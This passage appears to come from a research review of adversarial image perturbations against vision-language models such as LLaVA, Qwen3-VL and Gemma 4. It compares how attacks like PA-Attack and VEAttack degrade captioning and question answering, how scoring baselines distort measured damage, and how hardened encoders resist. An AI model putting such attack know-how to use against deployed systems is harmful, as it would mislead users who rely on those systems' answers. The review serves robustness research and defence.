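Using a strong attack, APGD, Cui and colleagues lowered the VQAv2 scores of LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP to 44.6, 40.7 and 39.6. The clean scores ranged from 66.9 to 78.4, so the attack brought the three models much closer together. This is a rough check, but we would expect that result if the attack had reduced all three models mostly to guessing.

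LLaVA's no-image score may understate what its language model can do with text alone. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA does consistently worse on text-only questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it. Giving LLaVA an unrelated photograph would be a useful second baseline, because LLaVA would then receive its usual kind of input.

Baselines also vary widely between benchmarks. In tests of recent models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the image raised accuracy by 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions, and by 0.773 on DocVQA, which asks about documents. On some newer tests, models can guess few of the answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 1% to 9% of the questions correctly without the image. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave models two options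 for each question, so guessing would score about 50%. When the researchers restored the original two to five options for 192 of the questions, the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points.

### Damage measured from the no-image score

The damage that attacks appear to do to LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2 differs greatly between the two baselines. All the attacks in the table have a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | VQAv2 score | Ordinary SRR | SRR with baseline 37.65 | SRR with baseline 45.3 |
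|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, class token | 50.0 | 33% | 66% | 84% |
| End-to-end, made for captions | 45.9 | 38% | 78% | 98% |
| Undirected, patch tokens | 38.4 | 48% | 98% | 124% |
| PA-Attack | 32.5 | 56% | 114% | 144% |
| End-to-end, made for VQAv2 | 25.3 | 66% | 134% | 168% |

LLaVA keeps more than half of its VQAv2 score under the undirected patch-token attack by the ordinary measure, but the attack removes all or nearly all of the benefit of having an image by the corrected one. The same attack removes 94% of the captioning score. The difference between the two tasks would then come mostly from the scoring.

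This could also explain why the undirected attack gains so little on VQAv2 from more rounds or a larger budget. If the attack has already reduced LLaVA to guessing on most questions, further damage to the features would make little difference, whichever tokens it affected. Under the first explanation, the gain is small because the search keeps changing the same tokens.

However, three attacks in the table push the score below at least one of the no-image baselines, and VT-Attack reaches 21.4. Rates above 100% mean the model would have done better with no image. With no image, the model may guess that a banana is yellow, but if the attack makes the object look blue to the model, it may answer "blue". PA-Attack's advantage on VQAv2 could therefore come partly from adding false content, such as the clocks in its example outputs, rather than from damaging more attributes.

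A corrected rate of 100% also doesn't prove that the attack has destroyed all the visual information. Suppose LLaVA answers 38 of 100 questions correctly without the image and 75 with it. If it answers 38 correctly under attack, all of those answers may be guesses. Or 15 of them may still depend on the image, while false content introduced by the attack makes the model miss 15 other questions that it would otherwise have guessed correctly.

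The correction also shrinks the differences in Cui and colleagues' results. The next table covers LLaVA under the normal attack, using baselines from *MMTok*, with GQA's baseline in place of VQAv2's. The corrected rates are approximate because those baselines come from the 7-billion-parameter model, and the attacked model is larger. For POPE, the baseline is 50 because Cui and colleagues report accuracy instead of F1.

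| Task | Clean | Attacked | Baseline | Ordinary SRR | Corrected SRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption retrieval | 36.58 | 13.10 | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| VQAv2 | 78.43 | 64.38 | 37.65 | 18% | 34% |
| TextVQA | 62.14 | 51.44 | 41.66 | 17% | 52% |
| ScienceQA | 71.59 | 68.77 | 63.51 | 4% | 35% |
| POPE (accuracy) | 85.55 | 73.13 | 50 | 15% | 35% |

ScienceQA is no longer an outlier. Under the strong attack, LLaVA's TextVQA score falls to 40.27, slightly below the no-image score, and the corrected rate for ScienceQA reaches 85%. Under the normal attack, captions still degrade more than answers, so guessing explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from the strict retrieval test or from the attack on the captions.

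### POPE scores depend on how often the model says yes

F1 scores on POPE have a different problem. Suppose half of the objects in the questions are present and a model answers "yes" every time. Half of its "yes" answers are correct, so its precision is 0.5, and it finds every object that is present, so its recall is 1. Its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667 .$$

A model that always answers "no" finds none of the objects and scores 0. Both models have an accuracy of 50%, and neither uses the image. In general, a model that says "yes" to a share $q$ of the questions, regardless of the picture, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of $q$, which gives

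$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1 + 2q} .$$

*MMTok* reports that without image tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 44.6 and the newer LLaVA-NeXT-7B scores 25.8. Qwen2.5-VL outputs "no" for every question and scores 0. These scores differ even though none of the three models receives any information about the picture.

F1 is therefore a poor way to compare attacks once a model is close to guessing. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 42.8 under the undirected patch-token attack, 33.6 under PA-Attack and 58.5 under VT-Attack after 150 rounds. A model that ignored the picture would get these scores by answering "yes" to about 37%, 25% and 70% of the questions. VT-Attack may look weak on POPE only because it makes LLaVA answer "yes" more often. The share of "yes" answers would show whether this is the case, but Mei and colleagues don't report it.

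Scores can be hard to interpret even without an attack. OpenFlamingo-9B has an F1 score of 65.7 on clean images, which is lower than it would get by always answering "yes".

A model's tendency to answer "no" can also make some answers look robust. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested LLaVA on yes-or-no questions after blacking out parts of the pictures. As the blacked-out area grew, accuracy fell from 78% to 61% on questions whose correct answer was "yes", but only from 99% to 95% on those whose correct answer was "no". If an attack has a similar effect, answers to questions about absent objects will seem largely unaffected.

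### The choice of caption score

Caption scores, by contrast, can exaggerate the damage. CIDEr gives almost no credit for a fluent sentence about the wrong scene, so it can fall close to zero. *VEAttack* also scores the same COCO captions with four other measures. The table compares two undirected attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with score reduction rates in brackets.

| Measure | What it compares | Clean | Class-token attack | Patch-token attack |
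|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Short word sequences, weighted by rarity | 115.5 | 25.2 (78%) | 7.1 (94%) |
| SPICE | Objects, attributes and relations | 22.4 | 7.3 (67%) | 2.9 (87%) |
| BLEU-4 | Sequences of up to four words | 33.0 | 10.6 (68%) | 4.4 (87%) |
| METEOR | Matching words, including synonyms | 28.3 | 15.0 (47%) | 10.9 (61%) |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared series of words | 56.6 | 36.7 (35%) | 30.7 (46%) |

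The patch-token attack lowers the caption score by 94% on CIDEr but by only 46% on ROUGE-L, slightly less than the 48% drop on VQAv2. If captions had been scored with ROUGE-L alone, the contrast between captioning and question answering would not have appeared.

ROUGE-L isn't necessarily the better measure, because a caption can share "a", "on a" and "of a" with the human captions and still describe something else. Under the patch-token attack, ROUGE-L ends up near 30 on COCO, on Flickr30k and with a different model, MiniGPT-4, so an unrelated caption may score roughly 30. If so, the attack removes about 97% of the part of the score that depends on the image.

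SPICE is the most relevant of the five measures because it compares the scene content of the captions. The patch-token attack still lowers SPICE severely, so the captions do lose content. CIDEr exaggerates the damage more for weaker attacks. The class-token attack lowers CIDEr by 78% and SPICE by 67%, an 11-point difference that comes entirely from the choice of measure.

### Attributes that survive on single images

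Baselines and scoring rules can explain averages, but not why a model still recognises one thing in a single photograph and not another when the prompt contains no clue about either.

Captions provide the clearest cases, because the prompt "Describe this image" gives no clue to the picture's content. In the street example from *PA-Attack*, LLaVA still mentioned a walking man after two of the attacks. Mei and colleagues describe similar remnants in *VEAttack*. After an end-to-end attack, LLaVA's captions were wrong but kept phrases such as "in the water", "running" and "spraying water" from the original descriptions. After the undirected patch-token attack, the captions for the same pictures described unrelated things, including food and a game controller.

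Some correct answers are also hard to explain as guesses. Cui and colleagues show a strong-setting attack on an image of a building with a large clock. LLaVA describes a man on a bench with two companions, one of them a cat, but it correctly says that the clock face is blue. White would be a more natural guess, and InstructBLIP gives that answer under attack. A perturbation may leave large areas of colour recognisable even when the model no longer recognises the objects.

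Another of their pictures, of a white bird, may show both effects. LLaVA calls the animal a human but gets its colour right. It also answers "palm trees" when asked how one can tell that this is a tropical location, an answer it could probably have guessed from the question. Cui and colleagues chose these examples and did not ask LLaVA the questions without the image, so it is uncertain which answers came from the picture.

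Even if some attributes really do survive an attack, that doesn't show that the attack singled out certain attributes, because some questions need much less visual information than others. In *MMTok*, giving LLaVA two image tokens, chosen partly to match the question, raises its POPE score from 44.6 to 69.0, and giving it eight raises the score to 78.5. On GQA, two tokens raise the score only from 37.7 to 40.6, and eight raise it to 49.1. If an attack left a few tokens readable anywhere on the bus, LLaVA might still say that there is a bus but fail on harder questions about the scene.

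## Newer models and encoders trained to resist attack

Most of the experiments so far use one encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, in models from 2023. But attacks also degrade captions more than answers in PaliGemma and Qwen2.5-VL, which have other encoders, so the effect is not limited to one version of CLIP. It is less clear whether it holds in the newest models, or in encoders trained to resist attack.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

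In the supplement to *PA-Attack*, Mei and colleagues attacked InternVL2-8B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Every attack used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ran for 300 rounds. RealWorldQA tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, and ODinW-13 asks the model to find objects in 13 image collections and draw boxes around them. The table gives scores, with reduction rates in brackets.

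| Attack | Qwen3-VL, RealWorldQA | Qwen3-VL, ODinW-13 | InternVL2, RealWorldQA | InternVL2, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 35.5 | 62.5 | 88.6 |
| VT-Attack | 68.2 (7%) | 33.9 (5%) | 45.4 (27%) | 77.4 (13%) |
| VEAttack | 58.2 (21%) | 14.4 (59%) | 46.4 (26%) | 63.8 (28%) |
| PA-Attack | 57.0 (22%) | 9.8 (72%) | 43.4 (31%) | 64.8 (27%) |

PA-Attack removes almost three quarters of Qwen3-VL's detection score but less than a quarter of its RealWorldQA score. Guessing could explain the whole difference only if Qwen3-VL scored about 50 on RealWorldQA without the image, and Mei and colleagues don't report that score. They also didn't ask either model for captions, so these results compare question answering with detection rather than with captioning.

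PA-Attack's prototype and token weights add little on question answering. Its lead over VEAttack on RealWorldQA is 1.2 points for Qwen3-VL and 3 points for InternVL2. With 500 questions, as in the main experiments, each score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. VEAttack does one point more damage on POPE, but this difference means very little, because a model that answered "yes" nine times in ten regardless of the picture would score 64. VT-Attack, which did well on VQAv2 with LLaVA, hardly affects Qwen3-VL.

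Banerjee and Saifuddin included a 2026 model, the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, in their tests of the undirected patch-token attack. They used ten rounds at 4/255.

| Questions | Clean | Attacked | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, objects | 68.1 | 60.0 | 12% |
| GQA, relations | 53.3 | 37.7 | 29% |
| Spatial-MM, one object | 90.2 | 77.1 | 15% |
| Spatial-MM, two objects | 68.2 | 53.4 | 22% |
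| ReXVQA (chest X-rays), presence | 77.6 | 17.5 | 77% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays), location | 70.0 | 17.8 | 75% |

On photographs, Gemma 4 loses more on relations than on objects, as LLaVA does. On X-rays it loses about three quarters of both scores and falls below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The attack may make it detect false findings, or it may stop choosing a valid option. MedGemma, a medical model from the same family, keeps 86% of its ReXVQA score under the same attack. The kind of attribute therefore only partly determines which answers survive, and the type of image and the model's training can matter far more.

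Captions remain easy to spoil in newer models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, pushed the encoder's features away from their clean values in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. At a budget of about 13/255, another language model judged that at least 93% of one-sentence descriptions no longer matched the original. Larger budgets added little. Steering the description toward a randomly chosen image was much harder, with success rates from 2% to 41% at the same budget. They didn't ask the models any questions about the attacked images, and the attacks on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described earlier also have only caption results, so there is still no direct comparison of captions and answers on a 2026 model.

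### Training an encoder to resist attack

Researchers can also vary the encoder by keeping CLIP's architecture and changing its weights. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the encoder during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack does less harm. TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 hardened this way, appear throughout this literature.

TeCoA attacks CLIP as a classifier. It compares a perturbed ImageNet photograph with phrases such as "A photo of" followed by each class name, and trains the encoder to match it to the right one. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced, uses no labels. It trains the encoder $\phi$ to give a perturbed image the same vector that the original CLIP, $\phi_0$, gives the clean one:

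$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \phi(x_i + \delta) - \phi_0(x_i) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Both methods need only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The hardened encoder can replace the original inside LLaVA without further training. FARE loses less accuracy on clean images because it trains the encoder to match the original's output, which LLaVA is already trained to use.

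In both methods, $\phi(x)$ comes from the class token, and neither loss includes the patch tokens that LLaVA takes as input. The patch tokens become more stable only as a side effect, because the class token depends on them.

That side effect is substantial. The next table combines the results of Mei and colleagues' attacks on hardened encoders with the clean scores and end-to-end results that Schlarmann and colleagues obtained for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The reduction rates are approximate because Mei and colleagues state neither their budget nor which versions of the encoders they used. The table is based on the assumption that they used the versions trained at 4/255.

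| Encoder | Attack | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | None | 88.3 | 48.6 | 20.7 |
| TeCoA | VEAttack | 43.9 (50%) | 24.2 (50%) | 16.5 (20%) |
| TeCoA | PA-Attack | 25.8 (71%) | 15.1 (69%) | 10.6 (49%) |
| TeCoA | End-to-end | 35.3 (60%) | 19.5 (60%) | 9.3 (55%) |
| FARE | None | 102.4 | 61.6 | 27.6 |
| FARE | VEAttack | 51.1 (50%) | 34.1 (45%) | 22.2 (20%) |
| FARE | PA-Attack | 47.5 (54%) | 30.7 (50%) | 14.1 (49%) |
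| FARE | End-to-end | 40.9 (60%) | 22.8 (63%) | 10.9 (61%) |

VEAttack removes 94% of the COCO score with ordinary CLIP but only half with either hardened encoder. With the hardened encoders, its effect still differs between benchmarks, as it removes only a fifth of the TextVQA score. If Mei and colleagues used the versions trained at 2/255, the losses would be about 54% for COCO and 31% for TextVQA, still a large gap.

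The end-to-end attacks, each made for the task being tested, do similar damage to all three scores. The TextVQA score can therefore fall much further with these encoders, so guessing can't explain why the undirected attack fails to lower it.

PA-Attack makes up most of the shortfall. With FARE, its reduction rate is only 4 percentage points higher than VEAttack's on COCO but 29 points higher on TextVQA. These results support Mei and colleagues' claim that undirected attacks reach only a few attributes. They are stronger evidence than the results on ordinary CLIP because the caption scores here had plenty of room to fall, yet the extra damage was still mostly to the answers. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of guidance from the effects of the full attack's token weights and extra rounds, and Mei and colleagues did not test VQAv2.

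### Perturbations made on hardened encoders

In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues made perturbations on one encoder and tested them on models with a different encoder. They used a perturbation size of 8/255 between versions of CLIP and 16/255 for the last three models, which have other encoders. The scores are for COCO captions.

| Perturbation made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
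|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP ruin LLaVA's captions when LLaVA uses ordinary CLIP but barely affect them when it uses a hardened encoder. Those made on a hardened encoder degrade the output of every model in the table. The first result also holds for end-to-end attacks. Hossain and Imteaj (2025), in *SLADE*, made adversarial images on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA-7B, which scored 23.5 with ordinary CLIP and 108.2 with FARE.

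Attacks also transfer better on image-text retrieval when the source encoder has been trained to resist attack. When Mei and colleagues replaced CLIP with FARE as the source, the success rate against ALBEF rose from 16.6% to 35.4% for caption retrieval and from 32.2% to 48.8% for image retrieval.

They explain this by how each encoder responds to fine noise. Such noise strongly affects ordinary CLIP but not other encoders, so an attack can succeed by exploiting that weakness alone. FARE no longer reacts to it, so the search must make larger changes to features that other encoders share. As evidence, they plot how far CLIP's patch tokens move in each round, and the tokens move furthest under perturbations made on FARE.

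This reading fits the earlier derivation, in which an undirected search favours the direction the encoder amplifies most. Adversarial training penalises the encoder for amplifying such directions. If training made the two tokens in the earlier example respond equally, the undirected objective would no longer favour either.

That would mean the encoder's uneven sensitivity is part of why attacks change only a few attributes, since the same undirected objective would produce narrow changes on ordinary CLIP and broad ones on FARE. A missing direction would not be enough on its own to make an attack narrow. Either a prototype or a hardened source encoder would then help broaden the changes.

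Larger feature changes are evidently not always more harmful. The perturbations that move CLIP's tokens furthest leave LLaVA with a caption score of 38.7, whereas those made on CLIP itself leave it with 3.7. One possible reason is that the plot measures changes in the tokens' values, and much of that change may be in the length of the token vectors.

An attack made on TeCoA lowers the score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, but an attack made directly on FARE lowers it only to 48.6. The corresponding scores for OpenFlamingo are 22.6 and 36.4. The undirected search on FARE therefore misses a much more damaging perturbation within the same budget. This agrees with the general claim in *PA-Attack* that maximising distance is a poor guide to damage, but it doesn't show that the damage is limited to a few attributes.

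Third, when VEAttack attacked hardened encoders, it removed half of the caption score but only a fifth of the TextVQA score. If these encoders forced broad changes, the two scores should fall together. One possible reason for the gap is that LLaVA already reads less text with a hardened encoder, so the answers it still gets right may rely on large, clear lettering that is difficult to disrupt.

The source-target table covers only captioning, so it can't show whether a perturbation made on FARE would also make LLaVA with ordinary CLIP answer more questions incorrectly.

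Perturbations made on an encoder that differs from CLIP don't necessarily transfer well to other models. At 16/255, those made on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder cut that model's caption score to 9.1 but left LLaVA at 114.5 and Qwen-VL at 131.8. Perturbations made on Qwen-VL's encoder were just as specific to Qwen-VL.

### Defences that train on patches

If protecting only the class token leaves LLaVA exposed, training on patches should help. Hossain and Imteaj designed SLADE to preserve fine detail as well as the scene's overall meaning, so it combines a loss on the whole image with a loss on its patches. Captions under attack were best when the patch loss had a weight of 0.6, and worse when either loss was used alone. SLADE's patches are 32 × 32 pixels and CLIP's are 14 × 14, so they don't match LLaVA's image tokens one to one.

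Hossain and Imteaj tested the SLADE and FARE encoders in LLaVA-13B, using untargeted attacks at 4/255 on both captioning and question answering. With SLADE, the model's score fell by 24% on COCO, 29% on OK-VQA and 33% on VizWiz, which consists of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. With FARE, it fell by 27%, 26% and 41%. The attacks may have been weak, because the model with FARE still scored 90.5 on COCO, while a smaller LLaVA with FARE scored 40.9 in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues.

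The undirected patch-token attack is a more relevant test of a patch-level defence. Banerjee and Saifuddin ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with four encoders, including a version of SLADE they trained themselves. The table gives GQA accuracy before and after the attack.

| Encoder | Objects | Relations | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 85.7 → 70.0 | 57.3 → 35.9 | 63.1 → 42.8 |
| SLADE | 85.6 → 76.6 | 57.4 → 48.2 | 63.1 → 53.9 |
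| TeCoA | 74.6 → 73.4 | 46.5 → 45.0 | 52.1 → 50.7 |
| FARE | 78.8 → 76.9 | 50.2 → 47.8 | 56.0 → 53.7 |

Of the three hardened encoders, only SLADE was trained on patches, yet it loses the most accuracy under attack. It still ends up level with FARE because its clean accuracy is higher. That clean accuracy is almost identical to ordinary CLIP's, which suggests that SLADE's training changed the encoder less than TeCoA's or FARE's did. Protecting the class token alone can evidently make patch tokens quite stable, at some cost in clean accuracy.

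Banerjee and Saifuddin conclude that none of the defences closes the gap between object and relational losses, which they measure from ordinary CLIP's score on clean images. For TeCoA and FARE, most of the gap is already present on clean images. TeCoA loses 7.2 percentage points more on relations than on objects under attack, and 5.9 points more on clean images. For SLADE, the gap appears only under attack.

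These figures also suggest that guessing can explain only part of the contrast between tasks. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA loses 32% of its GQA score. If it would score 37.65 without an image, that is about 80% of the part that depends on the image. With FARE, it loses 4%, or about 12% after the same correction, which is still far less than the half of the caption score lost under VEAttack. But the two attacks weren't equally strong. Banerjee and Saifuddin used only ten rounds, and a hardened encoder may need many more.

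Other recent defences still train on the whole image. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pretraining, teaching the encoder to match perturbed images with their captions. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that TeCoA overfits to ImageNet's class names and that FARE remains weak against attacks on the link between image and text. Their method, DAFT, combines a loss like FARE's with one that pulls a perturbed image toward its own caption and away from the most similar caption of another image. They report better results than earlier defences on classification, captioning and question answering at 2/255.

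Wang and colleagues use "cross-task robustness" to mean that one hardened encoder helps on several tasks. Neither they nor Hossain and Imteaj report asking a model questions about an image that was perturbed to spoil its caption, so their results don't show whether a defence changes how attacks transfer between captioning and visual question answering.

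## Where the explanations conflict, and what would separate them

The four explanations are partly compatible. An undirected attack could concentrate on a few tokens, miss the regions a question depends on, and also look weaker than it is because LLaVA can guess many answers. But the evidence conflicts on whether concentrating an attack weakens it, whether the encoder's attention shows which tokens matter, and what the tokens that dominate an attack contain.

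### Does concentrating an attack weaken it?

In *PA-Attack*, Mei and colleagues argue that undirected attacks affect too few tokens. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that existing attacks are too sparse over the parts of the image that matter, and their GDA attack concentrates the pixel budget there. PA-Attack's token weights also concentrate the attack, and they slightly increase its damage to performance on VQAv2.

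Both complaints can be right, because one is about how many attributes an attack reaches and the other is about how thoroughly it changes the tokens behind each attribute. Suppose 85 of the 256 tokens in the bus photograph show the bus, 20 show the people and 15 show the sign at the stop, and that LLaVA misreads one of these only if an attack changes more than half of the tokens that show it.

- An attack that changes 100 tokens, spread evenly over the picture, reaches 39% of each object and spoils nothing.
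- An attack that changes 62 tokens on the bus spoils only the bus.
- An attack that changes 43 tokens on the bus, 11 on the people and 8 on the sign also changes 62, but spoils all three.

If LLaVA works like this, the best attack is broad over attributes and dense on the evidence for each.

Some results fit the idea that an attack needs both concentration and breadth. When Mei and colleagues varied how strongly the token weights favour high-attention tokens, the damage on COCO and TextVQA peaked when the weights were moderately unequal. In the GDA experiments, shifting the pixel budget toward the described regions spoiled more captions on both InternVL3 and LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues shifted at most 80% of the budget, so we can't tell from this test whether concentrating it further would do less damage. GDA's very small gain on TextVQA also fits, since the attack concentrated on what captions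 mention and did not broadly cover what people ask about.

The evidence from PatchOut, which uses only a random subset of patches in each round of the search, is mixed. Adding it to another attack lowered the share of spoiled captions on four of six open models, including LLaVA, where the share fell from 22.6% to 17.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these drops to lower perturbation density on key regions. But on OpenFlamingo the share rose from 53.4% to 70.9%.

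VT-Attack and VEV-UAP work well without meeting the proposed rule, since VT-Attack's changes hardly match the described regions and VEV-UAP's universal pattern can't be fitted to the objects in any particular image. Kim and colleagues also describe the encoder's weakness as concentrated, but in certain components rather than certain tokens. In their test on VQAv2 questions, the cosine similarity between the language model's last hidden states before and after an attack was 0.398 when the pattern targeted value vectors in the middle layers and 0.987 when it targeted them in all layers. Placement within the image may therefore matter only for attacks too weak to disrupt the whole encoder output.

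Researchers could test the rule without designing a new attack. They would save LLaVA's patch tokens for a clean photograph and its attacked version, then give the language model three mixtures of the two, each containing 60 attacked tokens. The first mixture would put all 60 on a single object, the second would divide them among several objects in proportion to their size, and the third would place them at random. The researchers would then ask about every object. If the rule is right, the second mixture should spoil the most answers, provided that 60 tokens are enough to cover most of each object. If only the number of attacked tokens matters, all three should spoil the same number of answers.

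### Does the encoder's attention mark the tokens that matter?

PA-Attack's token weights are based on the assumption that patches matter more when they receive more attention from the class token. To support this, Mei and colleagues masked some of LLaVA's image tokens and found that keeping the high-attention tokens preserved performance better than keeping random ones.

Research on token pruning, which speeds up models by discarding image tokens, supports the assumption too. *ACPruner* (2026) kept 22% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens and compared four ways of choosing them. Class-token attention worked best and preserved 98.9% of the model's performance. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) reports that when only 64 tokens were kept, choosing them by attention beat choosing them at random by 5% on TextVQA and 1.5% on POPE.

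In the GDA experiments, the encoder's most attended patches matched those of LLaVA's language model no better than chance. This does not necessarily contradict the masking result, because masking tests whether the remaining tokens are enough for the model to do the task, while overlap measures whether two parts of the model attend to the same places. The language model may depend on a token that it attends to only moderately.

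Random token selection is also a weak baseline. *LearnPruner* (2026) found that random tokens from the foreground did about as well as the highest-attention tokens from the whole image, so much of attention's advantage may come from avoiding the background. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) reports that in the deeper layers of LLaVA's encoder, similar tokens receive similar attention, so selecting by attention tends to pick clusters of redundant tokens. This redundancy hurts pruning but might help an attacker who needs dense damage.

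The difference between masking and overlap doesn't fully explain the conflict. *[CLS] Token Tells Everything Needed for Training-free Efficient MLLMs* (2024) also measured overlap and found that the patches the class token ([CLS]) attends to most match the language model's most important tokens better than random patches do. It used the top 64 and top 128 tokens. Since 128 is 22% of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, close to the 20% in the GDA experiments, the cut-off is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

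The choice of encoder layer might explain it. The same paper found that combining attention from several layers improved the match. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) found a stage in LLaVA-1.5's encoder where a few tokens dominate the updates. The foreground stands out before and after that stage. Attention from inside it could differ greatly from an average over layers. PA-Attack worked better with weights from the middle layer than from the final layer, which Mei and colleagues attribute to the middle layer's richer information about objects.

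A few dominant tokens could also explain why very unequal weights weaken PA-Attack. Suppose one patch draws 20% of the class token's attention and the other patches share the rest. With PA-Attack's weights, $e^{20a_j}$, this patch accounts for about a sixth of the objective. With $e^{50a_j}$, it accounts for about 99%, so the attack would target almost nothing else.

The missing experiment is a direct comparison of the two ways of choosing patches. Mei and colleagues compared encoder attention with random choice. Zhang and colleagues compared description-based regions with random choice, and found that captions lost more of their key words when they masked the described regions. A better test would mask equal numbers of patches chosen in five ways:

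- by encoder attention, repeated for several layers
- by the language model's attention
- by match with a description
- at random from the foreground
- at random from the whole image

For each way of choosing patches, the researchers would measure how much the probability of the correct caption or answer falls. If encoder attention does no better than choosing foreground patches at random, it only separates foreground from background. If it does better for captions but not for questions about small objects, it marks the main subject of the scene, and attacks weighted by it should transfer poorly to those questions.

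### What are the dominant tokens?

The tokens that dominate an attack may not represent individual attributes. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2 have roughly ten times the norm of the others. These outliers mostly occur in background patches that look like their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. The models located an ordinary token in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier 22.8% of the time. Outliers were much more useful for classifying the whole picture, with 79.1% accuracy on a set of aircraft photographs, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. They concluded that the network recycles redundant patches to store information about the whole image. The outliers disappeared when they trained models with a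 few extra tokens, called registers, to store this information instead. They also found outliers in OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has such tokens too. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that most tokens from its encoder have a length below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100. The language model gives each of these "attention sinks" about seven times as much attention as an ordinary token. When Luo and colleagues decoded single tokens into words, the sinks in 300 pictures of cats were strongly associated with "cat". LLaVA did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole when it received only the sinks, but it did better without them on detailed questions about complex images.

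An attack that mainly changes sink tokens could ruin the caption, but these results suggest that some answers would stay correct because the ordinary tokens still supply the details needed to answer many questions. Sinks could also explain why the same few positions dominate PA-Attack's heatmaps. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks as concentrated near image boundaries, so they might stand out even in an average over many photographs.

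Banerjee and Saifuddin found that an undirected attack often harms answers about spatial relations more than answers about objects. If the attack mainly disturbed a summary of the scene, we would expect the answers about spatial relations to survive better, because they are more detailed.

Cosine similarity also makes sinks a poor target. By the earlier approximation, the same small sideways change affects cosine similarity only a quarter as much for a token of length 100 as for one of length 50. An undirected attack would favour sinks only if pixel changes moved them at least twice as far as the shorter tokens.

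Researchers also disagree about what the outliers contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates them with structure and texture more than with high-level concepts in self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2. The survey mentions a different role, in which outliers vary little between images and act as a constant that stabilises attention. *See What You Are Told* (2025) treats sinks among the image tokens as having little meaning. According to Luo and colleagues, blocking the flow of information from these sinks to the text had little effect in that paper's experiments. But Luo and colleagues argue that earlier work identified sinks by criteria taken from language models, and so may have confused sinks from the encoder with ones that form later.

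*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) shows that an attack through attention sinks needn't be narrow. Its attack manipulates the sinks to make models hallucinate, and increases errors about objects, attributes and relations. The paper tests transfer to other models, including GPT-4o, but not from captioning to visual question answering.

Another explanation for poor transfer is that tokens with extreme gradients reflect quirks of the source model, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*. Their method, TGR, zeroes the gradients of the tokens with the largest and smallest values in each component of the encoder during backpropagation. With perturbations of size 16/255 made on the classifier ViT-B/16, this raised the average attack success rate on four ordinary convolutional networks from 29.0% to 42.7%.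 Success began to fall when TGR zeroed the gradients of more than three tokens at each extreme.

The reasoning behind TGR resembles PA-Attack's argument that a few tokens can mislead the search. But a token with an extreme gradient need not have an unusually large norm or change the most. All of TGR's tests used ImageNet classification, so the results concern only transfer between models.

In the GDA experiments, the closest this work comes to a cross-task test, Zhang and colleagues added TGR to the attack by Cui and colleagues. With TGR, the attack succeeded more often in image classification on seven of eight models but spoiled fewer captions on all six open models. On LLaVA, the share of spoiled captions fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. On TextVQA, the average stayed at 60.7%. Removing extreme tokens therefore doesn't reliably make an attack work on more tasks. Because each task had its own images,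 though, neither these experiments nor the other work on registers, sinks or token gradients tests whether one perturbed image transfers from captions to questions.

Researchers could first check whether the positions that change most under an undirected attack are those of the tokens with the largest norms, known as sinks. If they are, the next step would be to test whether the sinks make the attack narrow. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that create the sinks, and moves their activity into an extra token without retraining the model. Researchers could run the same attack before and after this change. If sinks make the attack narrow, it should spread over more patches and change more answers once they are gone.

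### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

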